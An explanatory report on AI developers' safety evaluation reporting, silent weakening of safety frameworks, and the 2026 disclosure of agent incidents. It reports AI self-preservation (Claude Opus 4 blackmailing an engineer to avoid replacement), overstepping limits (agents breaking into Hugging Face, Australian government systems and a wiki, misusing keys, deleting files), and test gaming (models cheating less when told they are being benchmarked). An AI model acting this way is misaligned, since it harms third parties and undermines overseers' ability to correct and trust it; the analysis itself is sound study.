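Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR AI, a nonprofit research organisation, checked whether six developers had published results both with and without safeguards for models released in 2024 and early 2025 (*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, 2025).

- **OpenAI** reported both kinds of result for its model o1.
- **Anthropic** tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without defining the term, and did not report how the models did with safeguards.
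- **Google** reported only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5.
- **Alibaba** published basic results with safeguards for Qwen-2.5.
- **Meta** wrote one vague sentence about Llama 3.1, to the effect that it had found no meaningful help for attackers.
- **DeepSeek** reported no safety tests of R1.

Bowen and colleagues then ran a small case study. They had no access to models without safeguards, so they measured dangerous knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger a refusal. They also rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make and counted how often the models complied.

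| Model | Correct answers | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 45% | Under 15% |

o1 looks as dangerous as GPT-4o if only knowledge is measured, and about as safe as Gemini if only compliance is measured. As a rough illustration, suppose a model helps an attacker only if it agrees to answer and knows the answer. GPT-4o would then help with about 36% of requests and o1 with at most 11%. If attackers got past the refusals, o1's figure would rise to over 70% but Gemini's only to 45%. Bowen and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept, and real attacks take much more than answers to exam questions.

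Leading developers now cover both sides more often. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic had published a 25-page report on Claude Opus 4's safeguards by mid-2025, separate from the model's system card. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 also includes results from both sides. OpenAI, however, runs its main tests of harmful conversations with only some of the safeguards on.

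These results are hard to combine because a score on a weapons test and the number of hours attackers spent without success have no common scale. A reader therefore can't calculate how much danger the safeguards remove. In their original paper, Bowen and colleagues recommended standard test methods and a legal duty to give both kinds of result to approved government bodies.

### Scores without an argument

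A developer that concludes from its tests that a model is not dangerous needs to explain what score would have meant danger. Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran AI Lab Watch, a website that tracked AI companies' safety practices, argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that the three leading developers mostly left out this explanation.

| Developer | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks |
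|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. o3 matched or beat experts on three of four tests, but OpenAI didn't explain why it was still below the threshold | Judged its models not good enough at professional-level hacking challenges, although its Deep Research model solved 70% of them |
| Google DeepMind | Gave Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests but did not say what result would change its mind | Reported low scores but no threshold |
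| Anthropic | Judged Claude Sonnet 4 to be below its threshold without explaining how it had decided | Wrote that Claude Opus 4 did better than an earlier model on simulated networks, but gave no scores |

More results might not have helped. The Future of Life Institute credited the same Anthropic card with a high level of detail on biological and chemical weapons, including more than ten evaluations and comparisons with human experts. But Stein-Perlman complained that readers could not tell which of these results mattered or what the thresholds meant.

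A low score is also reassuring only if the testers got the model to do its best. Stein-Perlman listed several cases in which they apparently had not:

- Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for an older Claude model on a set of AI research tasks, on which METR had previously got 0.51 from the same model.
- Google DeepMind reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, then recalculated the score to allow several attempts per task and got about 0.72.
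- Outside researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better methods and raised one result from 5% to 100%.

In each case the weaker method made the model look safer. Stein-Perlman chose these examples and said that public information did not allow a systematic check. He also agreed with Meta that its model was not dangerous, and objected only that Meta's tests could not have shown it.

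One commenter on the article defended Anthropic's thresholds by arguing that existing tests reveal little about real danger. That argument may excuse the thresholds, but it also implies that the test scores can't show that a model is safe.

OpenAI now treats GPT‑5.3‑Codex and GPT-6 Astra as highly capable in cybersecurity, so it has to show that its safeguards are good enough instead of arguing that the models are too weak to be dangerous. That raises a similar question about what result would count as failure. Anthropic still relies partly on the older kind of argument, because it judges that Claude Fable 5.1 falls short of its second threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

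Official guidance now includes some of what Stein-Perlman wanted. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), advises evaluators to state the purpose of a test, the model's exact configuration, and the uncertainty and limits of the result.

### Training models to pass the tests

A developer that uses the same tests to train and judge a model cannot be sure what a good score means. Ajeya Cotra raised this concern in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) on 25 September, after a series of incidents in which models had acted against their developers' intentions. She works for METR but was writing in a personal capacity. She argues that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but she finds it hard to tell whether training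 just taught the models to game the tests.

Cotra also thinks companies' claims about this risk are too imprecise to confirm or disprove. She therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce and publish much more evidence before anyone focuses on checking claims.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's shortform*, had described how the problem could arise. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 explained that the company ran the same evaluations on many versions of the model during training and used the results to guide further training. If a company continues until the model passes most of the tests and then releases it, the released model is bound to pass.

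Passing a test can be weaker evidence of safety when the developer has adjusted the model until it passed. Suppose half of a developer's candidate models are safe, and 90% of the safe models and 20% of the unsafe ones would pass a test. A model that passes then has an 82% chance of being safe. If the developer instead keeps adjusting every model until it passes, the chance is only 50%, unless the adjustments also make the models safer.

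Someone who had helped write the alignment part of that card replied that they had not meant it to reassure people. The writer was nervous about the results and wanted to give readers a clearer picture so they could decide whether to be nervous too. On this account, the tests were useful for finding problems, but passing them was not meant as proof of safety.

Researchers have found signs that some models behave better on tests than elsewhere. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts without the line and 7% with it. The line made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming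 task that had exploitable flaws but was not a trap.

peralice calls these findings very tentative, and they come from a few days' work. A model can also recognise a test without its developer having trained it to pass. Even so, they complicate good news from outside the companies, such as the finding reported by Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat. OpenAI uses the word "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about oversight or feedback outside the task itself, and warns that such reasoning may not remain visible in what the model writes.

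Training can also improve behaviour only in situations similar to the training material. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a model trained on documents intended to improve its behaviour did better on tests that resembled those documents. On tests in which it acted as an agent, OpenAI could not distinguish it from a model without the extra training. A developer that published only the first kind of test would have reported an improvement that did not show up in more realistic tests.

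Other evidence is more encouraging and suggests that training for a test can make a model better behaved in general, at least for faults that researchers already know how to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that raised a model's scores on safety benchmarks. The agents targeted ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. The best methods also reduced the faults on a benchmark that the agents had not used and in long simulated conversations, which would be unlikely if the model had merely learned the tests.

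Developers sometimes publish poor results too. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that use access keys they shouldn't, delete files or cross security boundaries to finish difficult tasks. It cites Anthropic's own system cards as the main other source of reports of this behaviour.

Readers could better judge how much of a score comes from training to the test if developers disclosed how much their training data overlaps with their tests. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, no company discloses this overlap adequately.

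### Which faults come from outside pressure

Safety would be hard to measure even without public criticism of AI companies. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks meant to measure the same aspect of safety, such as refusal or bias, often rank models quite differently. They point out that the rankings may differ because each of these concepts has many sides, not necessarily because any of the tests is bad.

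Poor documentation is also common among organisations other than AI developers. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 100,000 public results on AI models of all kinds. In 96.5% of cases, the report lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. When several organisations had reported the same measurement, their figures differed by more than 5% about half the time. But where developers and outsiders had reported on the same thing, outsiders supplied the basic details 16.6% of the time and developers never did. Commercial secrecy could explain this gap just as well as fear of critics could.

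If errors in the published results come from honest difficulty, they should sometimes make models look too dangerous and sometimes too safe, whereas a company trying to please critics should err towards looking safe. The record is mixed. Anthropic's early practice of reporting only results without safeguards made its models look more dangerous than they were in use, while Google's practice had the opposite effect. Google DeepMind's recalculated score also made its model look more capable of AI research, which the company's own framework treats as a risk.

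Some omissions are harder to blame on immature science. A company can say in advance what result would change its mind, even if it isn't sure at what point a model becomes dangerous. It can also stop presenting a reasoning test as evidence about bias. Companies that don't do these things may be avoiding criticism, or may find the old format convenient.

Pressure is a more plausible cause of training to the test, because a developer gains more from raising a published score as customers, raters and officials rely on it more. But a developer that sincerely wants to fix a fault will also train against its best test for that fault.

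There is little direct evidence of how pressure affects safety reporting. Ren and colleagues write that companies are especially prone to present capability gains as safety when they face public pressure or regulatory scrutiny, but their data cover benchmarks, not companies' motives. *Audit Cards* (2025) similarly argues that developers have incentives to game audits and influence what gets reported, citing studies of companies in other fields. A proper test would compare what the same company reported under heavy criticism with what it reported at other times.

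### Disclosing evaluations that went unpublished

One proposed remedy for selective reporting is for developers to disclose which evaluations they ran but did not publish. Even without seeing the other scores, readers who knew that a published result was the best of five could allow for the exaggeration.

*The Case for Publishing Negative Evaluation Results* supports the idea with evidence from psychology. Some journals accept papers based on their question and method, before anyone knows the results. In one comparison, 44% of these papers supported the hypothesis they tested, compared with 96% of papers published in the usual way. The gap suggests that a large share of disappointing results never reaches readers, though researchers may choose early acceptance for riskier ideas. It does not prove that the papers published in the usual way were wrong.

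AI developers could do something similar by listing their planned tests before running them. The reporting framework by Reuel and colleagues includes such advance registration, but their tool collects only published results, so it can't find unreported tests.

The proposal has practical problems. A developer may run the same test on hundreds of versions of a model during training, and a list of every run would be useless, so a rule would have to specify which versions it covers. Details of some weapons tests could help attackers, though a developer could report the subject and date of a test without its contents. And a company that feared criticism could comply by running fewer tests.

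## Are weakened safety commitments announced as openly as new ones?

AI developers have openly announced some of their most controversial retreats. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic explained at length why it was dropping its promise to pause development if it could not make its models safe enough. Developers say less about smaller changes. Their own accounts leave out most changes to their safety frameworks, and are somewhat more likely to leave out a weakened commitment than a strengthened one.

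The main evidence comes from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a September study from the Oxford Internet Institute. Zhu compared successive versions of each company's framework and checked which changes the company had told readers about.

### How the study traced commitments

Zhu collected every published version of twelve developers' safety frameworks, 43 documents in total. Seven developers had revised theirs: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the South Korean company Naver. For each revision, Zhu looked for the company's own account of what changed, such as a change log or blog post.

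The study covers 710 commitments across twelve revisions. It counts any statement of what a company will do as a commitment, whether the wording is as strong as "must" or as weak as "may". Zhu looked for each commitment from the older version in the newer one and classified it as kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, or moved to another document or a list of recommendations. Commitments that had no counterpart in the older version counted as additions.

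The results include only material changes. A change is material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who carries it out, how firmly it binds the company, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a test result. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, but rewording a sentence without changing its strength is not. If a company tightened a commitment in one respect and loosened it in another, Zhu counted the commitment as weakened.

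The next step was to ask what someone would learn from the company's account alone.

- **Announced:** In its April 2026 change log, Meta stated that its response to a "high" risk had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".
- **Partly announced:** Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now promises to do so at least every twelve. Its change log mentions "adjusting the update cadence" but not the direction.
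- **Silent:** OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models. In April 2025 it replaced this with a discretionary clause on outside testing, and none of the twelve items in its change log covers the change.

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the company's account does not identify. Let M be the number of material changes, P the number partly announced and S the number that are silent. The strict rate treats a partly announced change as silent, and the lenient rate does not:

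- **Strict rate** = (S + P) / M
- **Lenient rate** = S / M

When Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its framework with version 3.0 in February 2026, it made 86 material changes. It announced 28 of them, partly announced 31 and did not announce 27. The unannounced changes were 31% of the total, or 67% if partly announced changes are included. One of the unannounced changes ended a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

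### How much goes unannounced

Companies published an account of eight of the twelve revisions. In those eight, they only hinted at about a third of the changes, for example by naming the part of the framework affected without saying how it had changed. The share of changes left undisclosed was 64% if hints count as omissions (the strict rate) and 30% if they count as disclosure (the lenient rate).

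| Revision | Material changes | Announced / partly / silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Share of changed commitments that were weakened, removed or relocated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 79 | 35 / 32 / 12 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 86 | 28 / 31 / 27 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 42 | 18 / 14 / 10 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | 32 | 8 / 11 / 13 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
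| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | 27 | 14 / 10 / 3 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Meta, April 2026 | 81 | 27 / 20 / 34 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 21 | 3 / 5 / 13 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver, July 2026 | 24 | 7 / 11 / 6 | 71% | 25% | 73% |
| xAI, four revisions, February 2025 to June 2026 | 88 | No account published | – | – | 65% |

xAI has no silent revision rate because it published nothing about any of its four revisions. A reader would have had to compare the texts to discover, for example, that in August 2025 it had weakened a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Leaving xAI out of the pooled rates makes developers as a group look more open than they are.

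Longer accounts of a revision were not always more informative. Google DeepMind described its April 2026 revision in 358 words and had the lowest strict rate of unannounced changes, while Anthropic used more than 14,000 words for version 3.0 and had a higher rate. Companies that listed more separate items tended to leave less unannounced, but eight revisions are too few to establish this.

Anthropic is also the only developer that publishes redlines, copies of the new text with every edit marked. It has published them for five revisions, but not for the largest, version 3.0. Zhu traced one of these revisions and found that the redline marked all five material changes, while Anthropic's two written summaries left two of them unclear. But a redline doesn't show which edits matter, so Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and its direction. California law requires only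 the new text and a justification.

Sometimes a company changes a framework without issuing a new version. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced under the same version number. Most of the edits were trivial, but in March 2025 Meta narrowed its framework so that it no longer covered models that match but don't exceed the most capable ones. Anthropic withdrew the first three versions of its separate compliance framework, so readers can see its list of changes to that document but can't check the list against the old texts.

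### Weaker commitments get vaguer announcements

Companies weakened, removed or relocated 230 (75%) of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially. That share leaves out 173 new commitments, including 57 that Meta added in one revision, so it does not show that the frameworks became weaker overall. If every new commitment counted as a strengthening, the share would fall to 48%, but that assumption is generous because a new commitment can use wording as weak as "may".

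On the strict reading, 70% of changes that weakened, removed or relocated a commitment were silent, compared with 52% of changes that strengthened one. Most of the difference comes from partly announced changes.

| Type of change, where the company published an account | Announced | Partly announced | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or relocated (187) | 30% | 37% | 33% |
| Strengthened (54) | 48% | 22% | 30% |
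| Added (151) | 38% | 35% | 27% |

When companies strengthened a safety commitment, they were almost as likely to leave the change unmentioned as when they weakened one. But when they did mention a change, they were less likely to make its direction clear if the commitment had become weaker.

The difference also depends heavily on Google DeepMind. In its two revisions, the company clearly announced 11 of 17 strengthened commitments and none of 23 weakened ones. Without those revisions, the gap between the shares of strengthened and weakened commitments that were clearly announced shrinks from 18 percentage points to 6. The share was higher for strengthened commitments in seven of the eight revisions, but several of these comparisons include very few cases; OpenAI, for instance, strengthened only two commitments.

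Google DeepMind, for example, had set a threshold at which AI would be speeding up AI development substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024. In September 2025 it removed the number and changed the comparison to "historical rates", while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions. xAI's December 2025 framework required a model to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK, but six months later the company had replaced this limit with a general statement about acceptable risk.

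Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened commitments without a clear justification. They cautioned that companies may have learned from experience, or may have simplified a public document while keeping or even strengthening their internal practice. A company may also drop a number because it was badly chosen, or make a commitment vaguer because it has learned that critics will hold it to a precise one. Without an explanation, outsiders can't easily tell which reason applies.

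### Specialised staff or a better public face

Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed one to explain why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 despite warning signs. In a large organisation, specialists each see their own part of the work, and nobody sees how small departures from the rules add up. Similarly, the people who write a change log may record a revision's main themes and overlook dozens of smaller edits. If so, the log should be as likely to omit strengthened commitments as weakened ones.

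The other explanation is decoupling, where a company's stated policies differ from its practice. Such a company would publicise new commitments and say less about the ones it had loosened.

Many changes were only partly announced, which fits Vaughan's explanation, since a company that describes its revision theme by theme will leave out details. Zhu thinks decoupling better explains why weakened commitments are less visible, but does not conclude that anyone meant to hide them. The people who write change logs may simply be enthusiastic about the new measures they worked on.

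The case for decoupling is modest, because the difference is small outside Google DeepMind. The difference could also arise when a company shortens a long policy, deleting many details at once and describing the change as a simplification. Each deletion would count as a vaguely announced weakening, even if nobody had thought about how it would look.

### How reliable the figures are

Language models did much of the coding. Claude models helped with the first pass and did the later checks, and Zhu, who wrote the coding rules, settled disagreements. No other person coded the changes independently. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study.

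The coders agreed closely on whether a change was material and on its direction, but much less on whether the company had announced it. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, two more Claude models scored about 0.6 against Zhu's decisions. Researchers who use this scale usually want at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were about whether a change was fully or only partly announced.

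When Zhu rechecked the disputed cases, the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, while the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%. Both rates also depend on what is counted. The strict rate would be 49% if the test were only whether the company clearly announced at least one change in each affected section.

Nobody has done the same count for other industries, so it is unclear whether 64% is unusually high. Banks or drug companies might be no better at describing changes to their policies. The rate also weights every material change equally, so dropping a promise to pause counts the same as holding a meeting half as often.

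### Why developers said they loosened commitments

Developers explained some of their largest changes in detail, and competition was one of the main reasons they gave. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

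OpenAI also removed persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework*, which now focuses on risks that meet five criteria, such as being measurable and severe. The framework defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would address persuasion in other ways, including by limiting the use of its tools for political campaigning.

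Fortune (2025) reported objections to both changes. Critics of the decision on persuasion complained that OpenAI had made it voluntary to test whether a model could spread disinformation and undermine democracy. OpenAI had announced these two changes itself, which made them easy to criticise, but it had not announced the weaker promise on outside access.

Anthropic has gradually loosened its promise to pause. In its first policy, in 2023, it committed to pause training or delay a release whenever its safety measures failed to keep up with its models. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, that the company allowed itself an exception only in an "extreme emergency". The second version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.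 It also replaced the general promise to pause with one to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", which Zhu classes as a silent change.

Version 3.0 removed the remaining pause commitments, this time openly. Anthropic (2026) said that evidence about dangerous capabilities was much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that the company supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

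Anthropic also argued that no company could meet some of the later requirements alone. It cited the research organisation RAND, which judged in a report that protecting a model from the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped that governments would act by the time models became this capable, but found that they had turned towards competitiveness and growth instead.

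Anthropic also cited competition. In its new policy, quoted by PC Gamer, it warned that if one company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down by itself without regulation.

Another of Anthropic's reasons for the change, as Williams and Freund explain, was that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a danger threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. A strict commitment can therefore make a company's risk assessments less reliable. In place of the pause, Anthropic promised regular reports on the overall risk from its models and a public list of nonbinding safety goals.

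### What critics answered

Williams and Freund worried that dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Releasing such a model in breach of a public promise would have caused an outcry. Anthropic would probably get less attention if it published a report admitting that the risk is too high but defending the release. They also worried that other companies might use the decision as an excuse to weaken their commitments without offering new reports in return, though they hoped others would adopt such reports.

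Critics also faulted Anthropic's explanation for its new policy. They said the company had let people believe its promise was binding even though it contained exceptions, and that some of those people now trusted it less. The new policy also dropped radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyberattacks without explanation. Critics argued that if the problem was that companies could not act alone, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation.

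Williams and Freund nevertheless came to support the revision on balance. They thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause by itself, and preferred an open change to a promise that the company would break or escape through an exception. They also pointed out that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguards. Their argument makes sense only if the new reports are candid, but Anthropic still writes those reports, sets its own goals and mostly judges its own progress.

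The panel behind the AI Safety Index was harsher. In July 2026 it said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The panel called this "moving the goalposts". Axios noted that several of the panel's members are known for their concern about advanced AI. At least OpenAI, however, had not abandoned such promises entirely. METR found conditions for halting development in all four companies' frameworks in December 2025, and OpenAI did not issue a new version of its framework before the panel's report.

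Less than two months after Anthropic's revision, Meta decided to allow the release of some high-risk models with safeguards. This fits the pattern of imitation Williams and Freund feared, but the timing alone does not show that Meta was following Anthropic.

Accidents can also lead a company to rewrite its rules. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its safety framework because most of it dated from 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites two recent events as signs of growing risk. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the forthcoming Astra model showed signs of reaching the "Critical" level in cybersecurity.

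OpenAI announced a stricter practice along with the rewrite. It made continuous monitoring compulsory when it trains its most capable models by reinforcement learning, although this uses roughly 20% more computing power. It had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, Constantin reports, it had underestimated what the model could do.

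## Do developers pay a price for publishing bad news?

Developers that publish bad news about their models attract hostile headlines and sometimes official inquiries. In 2026, however, the harshest criticism was mostly about incidents that a company had reported late or not at all. It is much less clear whether developers lost customers or investment over either kind of criticism.

### The blackmail test

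In May 2025 Anthropic published a 120-page system card for its new model, Claude Opus 4. In one of the reported tests, Anthropic gave the model a job at a fictional company, with access to internal emails. The emails revealed that the company was about to replace the model with a newer one, and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. The testers also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its situation.

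Goldman (2025) describes in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* how the model frequently threatened to expose the engineer. According to the system card, it did so in 84% of runs even when told that its replacement shared its values. Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model could only accept replacement or resort to manipulation. The result therefore shows what the model might do when limited to those choices, but not how often it would behave similarly in ordinary use.

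News outlets reported in headlines that Anthropic's model "will scheme" and had "resorted to blackmail". In another test, the model alerted the authorities when its users seemed to be doing something unethical. People on social media attacked Anthropic for this "ratting behavior", and some said the results made users distrust both the model and the company.

Goldman thought other companies would probably now disclose less to avoid the same treatment. People who follow AI safety research complained that the press was punishing Anthropic for being the only company to publish such findings. Others argued that people were entitled to object to the whistleblowing because Anthropic had presented it as a desirable feature. But the system card had listed it among behaviours that could reach "concerning extremes".

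That disagreement matters because criticising a model's behaviour is different from punishing the developer for reporting it. But a company deciding whether to publish has little reason to separate the two, since it would avoid both by staying silent.

The coverage also singled out Anthropic for a problem that many developers shared. In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested 16 models from several developers in similar scenarios. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta each did so in 80%. Someone who had read only the May headlines could have thought Claude was unusually dangerous.

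There is little sign that the backlash made the leading developers publish less. Goldman's two examples of reticence, Google's late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's missing card for GPT-4.1, both predate the Claude Opus 4 card. Anthropic's cards grew longer afterwards. But outsiders would not know if a company had decided not to run a blackmail test, or had run one and not published the result.

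### Alarming findings as publicity

Alarming findings can also serve as publicity or support a company's policy goals. Before the Claude Opus 4 launch, an Anthropic product lead told Goldman that the company shared its safety standards to pressure all developers, in what it calls a "race to the top".

OpenAI's first statement about its models' attack on Hugging Face was also partly promotional. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the incident involved "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", mentioned an unreleased model "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol, and encouraged security teams to apply for access to its models. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, said the disclosure may have been partly marketing and pointed out that almost everything known about the incident came from the company responsible.

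A month later OpenAI asked California to go further than SB 53 and require developers to monitor new models during training and testing. It had lobbied against the law the year before. Darren Kimura, who runs a company specialising in AI control systems, says such rules could create a "moat" by imposing costs that smaller competitors can't easily absorb (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). He also thinks the rules may be necessary, though his own company might gain from them.

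A desire for publicity explains the tone of these announcements better than their timing. In two of the 2026 incidents, OpenAI waited for others to reveal what its models had done, which it would have had no reason to do if it had mainly wanted attention.

### Research that companies kept back

The best-known evidence that a developer held back research to protect its reputation concerns Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had made it harder for its researchers to publish, by introducing a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and requiring researchers to convince several staff members before publishing. Former researchers said the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make Gemini look less capable or less safe than its rivals.

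One current employee said Google DeepMind had stopped a paper that compared Gemini unfavourably with rivals such as GPT-4. The employee said the company had also blocked a paper about vulnerabilities in ChatGPT because publishing it might look like retaliation. Google DeepMind replied that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish and contribute to wider research.

This account is specific but relies on anonymous sources. It also mixes two motives, since an embargo on strategic papers mainly protects trade secrets, while stopping an unflattering comparison protects the company's image. The blocked ChatGPT paper suggests that managers wanted to avoid controversy in general, even controversy that would have hurt a competitor.

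The evidence about other developers is weaker. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work was unpublished, but he did not attribute this to concern about its reputation. An unnamed former OpenAI policy researcher said it had become harder to publish work describing a problem without a solution. Researchers at Anthropic have said they are fairly free to publish, and that teams weigh how useful a paper would be against the effort of writing it.

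Much unpublished safety work probably has a more ordinary explanation. Writing a paper takes time, many results are minor, and some would help attackers. It is conjecture that AI companies withhold important safety research to impress customers or avoid regulation. Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) did find something similar among self-driving car companies, which were reluctant to share crash data partly because they saw it as a competitive advantage.

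### How the 2026 incidents became public

In 2026 several developers learned that their AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks) had entered or misused other organisations' systems. These incidents are better evidence than unpublished papers because, for several of them, it is known when the company found out and when it told others.

| Incident | When the company knew | When it told those affected | When it told the public | What prompted disclosure |
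|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July | Hugging Face had announced the attack on 16 July |
| OpenAI and a German wiki, earlier in 2026 | Weeks before September, according to staff | Unclear | 5 September | Outside researchers and Reuters exposed it |
| OpenAI and Australian government systems, 18 June | Mid-August | 10 September | After the government had been told; public by 24 September | OpenAI reviewed past activity after the Hugging Face attack |
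| Google's Gemini and three companies | Nearly two months before the public did | Unclear | When a newspaper asked | The Wall Street Journal asked for comment |
| Anthropic's Claude and three organisations, summer | Unclear | Unclear | Summer | Unclear |
| Anthropic's Claude and a police website, July | About two months later | About two months later | October | Anthropic investigated its models' unintended actions |

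In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but did not name a culprit. Four days later, OpenAI connected the attack to its own models and told Hugging Face. It published a statement the next day. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* drew attention to the gap between the attack and OpenAI's confirmation.

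OpenAI says that for most of those ten days it had not noticed what its models were doing. But it had missed earlier warnings. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, an alert on 27 June led staff to discover agents misbehaving during a cybersecurity test, but the staff on duty decided the test did not need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI shut down an internal service that agents had compromised, but it resumed cybersecurity testing two days later. The attack on Hugging Face began that week. OpenAI conceded that "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response.

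The July statement mentioned neither alert and said that OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity internally. OpenAI may not yet have connected the events. A week later, OpenAI added seven bullet points. Forlini (2026) contrasted these with the victim's much fuller account in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. OpenAI's technical report eventually gave a detailed timeline, and the company let outsiders investigate its models' behaviour.

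Hugging Face was forgiving. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Representative Greg Casar (2026) was less satisfied. He had sent OpenAI questions about the July incidents, and on 2 September he called its answers "insufficient" because it had not released the logs he asked for. He added that the answers revealed "significant security errors". OpenAI's partial disclosure had given him more to criticise, but he was also demanding that it disclose more.

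**The German wiki.** OpenAI did not volunteer this incident. Researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents on a nearly abandoned wiki for German software developers and published their findings on 4 September, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Nolan (2026) reports that unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters they had known about the agents' activity for weeks, and that OpenAI confirmed it only after the Reuters story appeared.

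Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that OpenAI accepted that the public needed to know more about such incidents and promised to publish a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour. Four days after the acknowledgement, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to the company that its agents' efforts to evade safeguards were "more sprawling and significant" than it had disclosed. The wiki had made him doubt OpenAI's earlier account of its agents' conduct.

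An OpenAI model entered four Australian government systems on 18 June, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in mid-August and notified the government on 10 September, in a five-paragraph email to a public inbox. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), the email came 84 days after the access and about four weeks after OpenAI learned of it.

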